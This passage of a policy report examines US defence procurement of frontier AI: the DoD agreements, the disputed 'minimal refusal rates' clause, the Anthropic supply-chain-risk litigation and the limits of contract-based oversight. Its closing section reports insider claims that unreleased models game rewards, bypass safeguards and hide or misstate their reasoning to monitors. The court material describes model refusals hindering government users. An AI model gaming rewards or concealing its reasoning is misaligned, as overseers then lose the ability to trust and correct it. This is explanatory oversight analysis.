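OpenAI also described safeguards outside those two paragraphs. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices in the field, and it controls the filters around them. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved, and it can end the contract if DoD breaks the terms.

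On March 2, OpenAI added to the post a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data DoD buys from companies. OpenAI also said DoD had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the parties had not formally signed the revision. The public could therefore read the clause before it was binding.

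Google's agreement gave outsiders less text to examine. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, who complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. Google said it had the same red lines as OpenAI on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but outsiders would need to see the contract to judge whether Turner or Google was right.

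On May 1, 2026, DoD announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. It gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and describes the benefits in general terms, such as better situational understanding. It does not disclose prices, dates, models or contract wording.

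Some of the eight agreements may have been incomplete. According to the announcement, DoD had "entered into agreements" with every company, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Oracle joined hours after DoD announced the other seven.

The companies also sell very different things. Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, said the group included open-source providers, developers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies. Nvidia makes chips, software tools and open models, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the contracts covered. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, so outside researchers could not test one.

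*US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) cites a source familiar with the deals, who said DoD had agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights. If that is all DoD agreed to, it mostly promised to keep following rules that already applied to it.

The only figures in the May announcement concern GenAI.mil. More than 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, entering tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The figures show that the platform is popular, but not how often the agents make mistakes or what they are allowed to do.

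### Why DoD discloses less than civilian agencies

DoD's exemption from the AI use-case inventories covers the whole department, whether or not a particular use is secret. For example, DoD does not have to list any uses of GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work and has far more users than any civilian department has employees.

Some of the unlisted work closely resembles that of civilian agencies. When OpenAI announced its 2025 agreement, it said its AI could improve, for example, health care for service members and the analysis of purchasing data.

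The choice of contract reduces disclosure further, because other transaction agreements have no default terms that an outsider could look up in a public rulebook. The award data can also miss major changes. DoD and OpenAI extended their prototype agreement to classified networks in February 2026, but HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* had recorded only one change in value by the end of March, an increase of one dollar.

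Prototypes may also produce fewer safety records. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DoD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that some experimental and research contracts might not require testing or risk assessments, but that AI meant to address critical national security challenges very much needed these checks.

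Public contract records can later be deleted. DoD confirmed that it had erased records related to Project Maven, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. A spokesperson justified the deletion by citing two provisions of the FAR.

Classification justifies withholding details such as which intelligence reports a model processes or how it helps plan an operation, but it doesn't justify withholding every contract term. OpenAI published two paragraphs from an agreement for classified networks, and two days later it added wording that it had worked on with DoD. If the parties can publish the clauses that reflect well on them, DoD should have to explain why it can't release the others.

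### What DoD has to tell Congress

Congress has written some reporting duties into recent defense authorization acts, but the main ones concern autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires DoD to notify the defense committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that DoD approves and deploys, and the fiscal 2026 act requires notice when DoD waives the directive. These reports could reveal that DoD had put a frontier model in a weapon, but they would not normally cover a model that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets to an officer who makes the final decision.

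The fiscal 2026 act also required DoD to create a team to oversee how it assesses AI models. The team's work could eventually produce information about testing that Congress could request, which the weapons reports do not provide.

Congress gets little automatic notice of the agreements. The four prototype agreements that DoD signed in 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, and the law at the time required DoD to notify the defense committees in advance only if a prototype agreement was expected to exceed $500 million. DoD also has to send Congress annual information about its other transaction agreements, but GAO has found serious errors in the underlying data.

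Members of Congress can ask DoD for more detail, but it may not answer. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 6, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that, despite earlier requests, DoD had disclosed only that the May agreements allowed all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees DoD. Other members may have received classified briefings, but her letter suggests that a committee seat was not enough to see the contracts.

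Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes proposed during the negotiations. She also wanted to know:

- whether every company had accepted the same terms, and whether DoD had offered any of them terms it had refused Anthropic
- whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February 28
- how xAI's February agreement differed from the later ones
- how DoD checks targeting information that AI generates
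- what tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models

She asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. A letter from one senator has no legal force, but a committee could issue a subpoena, or Congress could require DoD to submit the agreements as a condition of funding. Axios reported in April that outside groups hoped to add safeguards for military AI to the next defense authorization bill, although action in Congress had stalled.

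### What a lawsuit uncovered

The Intercept got further than Warren by suing under FOIA, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026 it reported on more than 400 pages that DoD had released, including the 2025 agreements with all four developers and later amendments. Many passages were blacked out. Only OpenAI's documents include an agreement for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

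The pages show that DoD bought more than access to models. All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. DoD can give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies provide their best language models, comment on DoD's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading.

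Some of this work is educational. Company staff give seminars and join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or operation. Google agreed to lead several seminars on using AI responsibly and to brief DoD on the AI "tactics and techniques" of US adversaries, in classified and unclassified settings.

The exchange is also supposed to improve the models. The agreements describe "iterative refinement" of frontier AI for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and DoD work together. She thought it cast doubt on the limits that the companies say they have set. But the agreements do not necessarily contradict those limits, since a contract can include work on autonomous systems and still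 forbid a model from choosing targets alone.

The provision most relevant to overseeing frontier AI concerns "risk forecasting". The companies agreed to help DoD anticipate dangers from their next models and features, so that it can avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. OMB's current rules include no comparable provision for civilian agencies. Before anyone put a new model on a military system, DoD could have learned from a good forecast that the model would be much better at breaking into computer networks.

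Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and tended to emphasize risks that served their own interests, such as an AI arms race. She also saw a conflict of interest in letting companies report the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. Her concern about incentives is reasonable, since a developer has little reason to forecast that its next model will be unsafe to buy. But usually only the developer can test a model that is still in training. DoD would do best to get the forecast from the company and have someone else test the model when it arrives. The released documents show that DoD ordered forecasts, but outsiders have none to compare with what the models later did.

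DoD added deliverables as the work progressed. Their descriptions are blacked out on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the public knows that the agreements grew but not what DoD added.

The February 27 amendment with OpenAI, as The Intercept describes it, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the AI. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. OpenAI's post had presented its cleared staff mainly as a safeguard. An engineer can both act as a safeguard and help the military use the AI, but one whose employer wants a larger contract may find it hard to object to how the military is using the model.

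The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which DoD blacked out entirely. The section could describe who reviews the model's use, what OpenAI can see, or how either side reports a failure. The documents released for Google and xAI have no section with that name. This does not show that those companies accepted less oversight, because their agreements for classified networks had not been released.

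### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The most contested passage is in a document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day.

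A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. DoD may have wanted fewer mistaken refusals, such as refusing to summarize a report on roadside bombs because it describes explosives. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. The released text doesn't list requests the model should still refuse, so it is consistent with either reading.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes what happened when the publication tried to find out whether the clause was in force:

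1. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and had told DoD to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received was marked as a draft.
2. It asked the Justice Department lawyer representing DoD whether P00003 was the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.
3. The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Hours after the confirmation, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it because DoD needed more time to investigate.
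4. Trevor Tiedeman, a DoD official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was or why DoD had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped responding.
5. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an early draft from DoD, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that DoD had agreed to remove it. DoD's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Read literally, his statement does not rule out that the phrase appeared in an earlier contract that has since been replaced.

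OpenAI's account is plausible. Officials exchange many drafts during a negotiation, and someone could easily have filed the wrong one next to the signature page. The company had also said publicly in February that it would not supply models with their guardrails off. But the account depends on a document that neither side has shared, and it would mean that DoD's records staff, the officials who cleared the release and the government's lawyer all missed the error. The later amendment doesn't settle the matter, because DoD blacked out the text of its Mission Models section and left only the heading, which is the same as in P00003.

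Even if the phrase never became binding, OpenAI's explanation confirms that DoD proposed it. The public therefore knows something about what DoD wanted from a frontier developer, but can't check what it got. The difficulty extends to the rest of OpenAI's agreement:

| Date | Text | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Original prototype agreement | Redacted pages |
| February 6, 2026 | Version P00003 | A signed acceptance, and a text that the government says is not final |
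| February 27, 2026 | Amendment for classified networks | Redacted pages, and two paragraphs that OpenAI published |
| March 2, 2026 | Added clause on domestic surveillance | The wording on OpenAI's website, reportedly unsigned a day later |
| May 1, 2026 | Agreement announced alongside seven other companies' | A press release without contract wording |

An outsider can't reliably reconstruct the contract's text from these sources. It isn't clear whether the May announcement refers to a new agreement with OpenAI or the February one, which is presumably why Warren asked if the wording had changed. The award data show that officials modified an agreement but don't include the new text.

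DoD could solve much of this problem by keeping a single up-to-date copy that incorporates every signed amendment, and releasing it with the same redactions each time. Readers could then easily see when a clause had changed, even if some of the wording stayed secret. As of early December 2026, neither the promised final version of P00003 nor the classified-network agreements with Google and xAI appear to be public.

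### How far the released pages help an overseer

The pages are much more informative than the award notices, but they leave large gaps on all six of the questions an overseer would ask:

| Question | What the released pages add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | The companies must provide their best language models | The models in use, and when they change |
| Which office uses it, and for what? | Prototypes for the whole military, from logistics to intelligence and warfighting; OpenAI engineers can work at combatant commands | The units and tasks |
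| What data, tools and power to act does it have? | DoD may share test data and mission briefings with the companies | What the deployed models can read or do without approval |
| What limits apply? | OpenAI's amendment has a section on oversight | The contents of that section, and the terms for Google and xAI on classified networks |
| What did testing find? | The companies must brief DoD on performance, and OpenAI's deliverables include testing | The results |
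| What has gone wrong since? | Nothing | Any record of failures |

The missing version numbers matter more when an agreement requires the best models. The best model in July 2025 was no longer the best a year later, so the military's AI can become far more capable without any change to an agreement's wording. DoD might learn of such a change in advance from the risk forecasts, but nobody has released a forecast.

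News reports have sometimes shown more than the contracts do about how the Pentagon uses AI models. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's award notice would not have revealed this.

The developer may not know much more. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. OpenAI's engineers may be better able to notice a failure if they work alongside the people using the model. The blacked-out oversight section might show whether they have to report failures, and to whom.

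## Limits on use written into contracts, and whether they hold

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, always under a policy limiting its use. By January 2026 the military version of the policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks and attacks a target without a human decision. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed DoD's attempt to remove the two bans.

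DoD had not previously treated the bans as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million prototype agreement.

### How the negotiations failed

In autumn 2025 DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address".

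On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every DoD contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, DoD would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, DoD might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. It is hard to see how Anthropic could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

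DoD offered wording that week that included some of Anthropic's language. But Anthropic thought DoD could still set the limits aside when the department considered this necessary, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving DoD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours.

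The negotiations continued anyway. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, DoD's Emil Michael emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

DoD designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Congress worded differently and which send challenges to different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
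| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain why to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
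| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws let DoD keep a supplier out of certain contracts and subcontracts, but neither supports Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the defence contract clauses implementing the 2010 law apply only to work on covered defence contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department took a similar position in court, saying that under the 2010 law a contractor could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a DoD national security system.

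### The August ruling against DoD

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the 2010 law. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts such as hacking and hidden code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

DoD had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, which Lin took as a sign that DoD had found its reasons after making the decision.

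The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might poison a future model. Lin replied that DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

Lin also found that DoD had denied Anthropic due process by penalizing it without first giving it a chance to respond, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. Michael's memo was strong evidence of retaliation, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

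The judge blocked Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. But she did not require DoD to buy Claude, and she rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The September ruling for DoD

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 law went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as that law requires. In April, the three judges who later decided the case declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference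 during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. He concluded that DoD therefore could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

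Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that DoD had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, he relied on the timing. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, but DoD took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

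Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the designation. She therefore did not need to decide the free speech claim.

The judges' disagreement about motive is hard to resolve from the timing, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both criticised DoD publicly and refused the contract term. Michael's comments about the press in his memo favour Lin's reading, but the majority can answer that DoD might have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

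Lin's findings also weaken the majority's examples. In the refusals she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The military dispute involved a comment to a software vendor in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use. Amodei then told DoD that the company had no objection.

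The majority's broader worry is more persuasive, since nobody can predict every request a frontier model will refuse. But this is true of all frontier models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A new contract term also would not have changed how Claude had been trained.

### What has happened since

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for basing key parts of its decision on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

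CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The criticism is unsurprising, since CCIA is a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the legal point matters to any vendor with a usage policy, because the law covers much more than sabotage if refusing a contract term can count as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product.

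By late November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, DoD can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the department, while Lin's ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude.

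### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It published three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Yet it accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI argued that its cloud-only deployment, filters and security-cleared staff gave it stronger protection than companies that rely on usage policies have. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud models can still drive automated decisions but are easier to cut off than models running on equipment in the field. A weapon that must keep working when it loses its connection could not depend on a cloud model.

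OpenAI accepted weaker contract wording than Anthropic wanted but kept more technical control than Anthropic had. This arrangement does not fit well with the appeals court's reasoning. If DoD mainly fears that a vendor's restrictions could interrupt an operation, filters run by OpenAI seem at least as risky as a contract ban that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

OpenAI's original contract with DoD restricted only the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Critics pointed out that DoD could still buy location, browsing or financial data from brokers. After a backlash, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked DoD to rework the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The new text bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This is an improvement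 because it restricts a practice that existing law may allow.

But the new wording covers only intentional surveillance and begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Suppose an analyst asks the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in a purchased file of phone locations, most of them belonging to Americans. DoD could say it was intentionally tracking only the agent. DoD's lawyers would make that judgement first, probably in secret.

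The weapons limit gives DoD even more discretion because it depends on other rules that require human control. Bloomberg Government found that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" closely followed an existing DoD policy. Unless the contract holds DoD to that policy as it stood at signing, DoD could loosen the limit by changing the policy.

### Who should decide

DoD's case rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can end a programme's funding, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Another company might refuse to help arm an ally, or change its policy during a war. If each supplier set its own limits, a commander would have to know which model was behind each tool before using it. Michael said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that DoD call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans,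 which would work poorly during a missile attack. The appeals court's majority largely accepted DoD's argument, writing that the President and Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic can accept most of that and still refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei wrote that DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model that a buyer may not, such as how it fails when a situation differs from its training. The law can also lag behind technology. Buying phone location data may be legal partly because tracking even a few hundred people with it used to take many analysts. An AI system could use the same data to profile millions.

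This argument weakens if only a few companies make good enough models. If all of them refused the same use, they would in effect set national policy. But DoD was not in that position, since Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors.

There is also a good case against settling these questions in a private contract. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to decide, and Altman later said OpenAI's announcement was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The resulting terms are mostly secret and may differ between companies. If Congress wants a person to approve every lethal strike, it can require this for all weapons, whether they use Claude, ChatGPT or DoD's own model. Congress can also make officials testify about compliance.

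Congress is best placed to make a lasting rule, but its efforts on military AI had stalled by spring 2026. Until it acts, a vendor can refuse uses the law does not yet address and so keep its own model out of them. DoD is not trapped by such a refusal because it has the right to choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about how much further DoD could go in penalizing the refusal.

### Who can check what happens on a classified network

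Lin found that Anthropic's usage limits for military users were "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see DoD's prompts or directly observe how DoD uses Claude. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. DoD could have broken either ban without Anthropic knowing.

OpenAI's arrangement offers more chances to notice a breach, but a filter cannot always identify the purpose of a request. If it receives 10,000 phone numbers and an instruction to match them with home addresses, for example, it may not be able to determine whether the owners are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. An engineer with a security clearance could ask, but may not work with the unit concerned and could not tell the public about a classified answer.

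A vendor that can stop a forbidden use can usually also stop a permitted one by mistake, so DoD has reason to resist giving vendors that power. Compliance can be checked without it if the contract requires the system to keep a log that users can't alter and gives DoD's inspector general access to it. For Claude, the inspector general could start with the prompts that received the highest risk scores. Congress's intelligence and defence committees could receive the number of suspected breaches and the details of serious ones. This would protect operations from vendor interference better than OpenAI's filters do, and give outsiders more assurance than Anthropic's contract did.

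### What a vendor can do about a breach

OpenAI says it can end its agreement if DoD breaks the terms, but that would stop the lawful uses of the model along with the unlawful one. Termination can also be dangerous for the vendor. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

Other remedies are usually weak, since money awarded after a long dispute does little for someone the government has already watched. A vendor that sells through an intermediary may have even weaker remedies. DoD's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so if a military unit had breached it, Anthropic might have had to bring its complaint against a partner such as Palantir.

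Better contracts would let the vendor respond to a breach in smaller steps, such as suspending access for one unit, requiring an investigation by the inspector general, or taking an urgent dispute to an arbitrator with a security clearance. None of these would help if the vendor never learned of the breach.

### Changing the terms, and people outside the contract

The two parties can also agree to remove a limit. The NSA cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, which is a meaningful barrier, but OpenAI and DoD could sign one without telling anyone.

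OpenAI published its March change because it wanted to reassure critics. It would have less reason to publish a change that weakened a limit, and no general rule requires it to. DoD could promise in the contract to publish any change to a use restriction within, say, 30 days, leaving out classified details.

The Americans a surveillance clause is meant to protect take no part in negotiating it. US courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and the wording OpenAI has published does not clearly give it. Someone who suspected surveillance could sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute instead, but would first need evidence that it had happened. The contract gives that person little extra protection unless OpenAI discovers the breach and is willing to act.

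### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

DoD has used its buying power to demand fewer limits, although people who want to make AI safer through procurement often assume that the government will push for more safeguards. Besides Hegseth's January order, DoD proposed "minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI's military models, and GSA's first draft clause would have required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

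Some of these demands are reasonable. A disease control agency needs answers to questions a public chatbot might refuse, and the CDC's trouble with the commercial version of Claude shows that safeguards can hinder legitimate work. The safest response is to adjust the model for the particular job and test it again, as Anthropic did in part by building a separate government version. A contract that grants a general right to every lawful use doesn't require either step.

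Contract conditions are a poor substitute for safety rules that apply to everyone, because they depend on what the buyer wants at the time. An administration that cares about dangerous capabilities could demand strict testing and incident reports, and the next could drop them when the contracts come up for renewal.

### How much bargaining power each side has

Anthropic's agreement with DoD had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if DoD had spent it evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

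| Amount | Dollars | Compared with that quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| What DoD obligated at signing | About $2 million | 0.01% |
| One quarter's share of the ceiling | $25 million | 0.15% |
| The whole ceiling | $200 million | 1.2% |
| Lowest reading of the "multiple billions" that Anthropic said it could lose in 2026 | $2 billion | 12% |

Anthropic could lose the contract with little effect on its revenue, but a smaller company might not be able to. A start-up with sales of $50 million a year would triple its revenue with a contract worth $100 million a year, so it would probably accept almost any lawful term.

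The designation gives DoD far more power over Anthropic than the contract did. The figure in the last row of the table is at least ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other DoD-related customers. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had already switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

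These estimates come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the harm look large. Its quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion. The government cited the company's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done little damage. Lin gave this little weight because on March 26 she had suspended the measures challenged in her court. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, so the growth does suggest that Anthropic can survive losing DoD's business. It can't show what would have happened if Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had taken full effect.

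DoD may also be able to put pressure on a vendor's other customers without issuing an order it could defend in court. In March the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher warned clients, in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), that it could not rule out DoD threatening companies that kept dealing with Anthropic outside government work. A contractor with $5 billion in military sales would be unlikely to risk those sales to keep a chatbot it could replace.

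Anthropic has some bargaining power too. In April, weeks after the designation, it discussed possible work on Mythos, a new model it was first offering for cyber defence, with White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. A developer with a model the government badly wants can hold out for limits that a less capable competitor would have to give up, but that power may last only until a rival releases something as good. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said DoD could simply have stopped doing business with the company if it didn't trust the model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the full appeals court agrees with him, a large developer could refuse a term and lose only a small contract. If the September ruling stands, any developer that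 negotiates with DoD will also have to consider the risk to the rest of its defence-related business.

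## Frontier AI that government purchasing does not reach

Award data, inventories and contract clauses all depend on a government buying or using a model. Frontier developers do much of their work without that government as a customer. They sell models to private companies and foreign governments, train others they may never sell, and sometimes publish models for anyone to download.

### Models outside the records

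In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff had reportedly found the models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

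Outsiders know about the unreleased models mainly from what they have done. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

An agency that has not bought a model has no award to report, no use to list and no contract that entitles it to a system card. GSA's clause on model changes covers only what a contractor supplies to the government, so a developer could use a much stronger model internally for a year without having to notify any agency. The risk forecasts in DoD's 2025 prototype agreements come closest to an exception, since they could cover a model still in training.

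Some risks arise during training, long before a sale. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns a reward for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at gaming the reward, and may bypass safeguards if cheating raises the score. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it. A benefits office that tests a finished chatbot on 500 questions would not learn how the developer's internal models behave.

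Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, supports this. Keeping models internal would also make procurement records less informative. Some people favour selling products for science or business while keeping the most capable models inside the company. An agency might then buy a tool for finding software flaws, and its records would describe the tool but not the model that helped build or run it.

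Sales to other customers leave a bigger gap in dollar terms, because DoD's agreement with Anthropic was tiny compared with the company's total revenue. A bank or a foreign ministry can buy the same model as a US agency, perhaps with different safeguards, and federal award data will not include the sale.

Downloadable models can spread without any sale. For example, anyone with suitable computers can run a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A civilian agency that did this would still have to list the use in its inventory unless an exemption applied, but a private company or a criminal would not.

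### Testing at the Commerce Department

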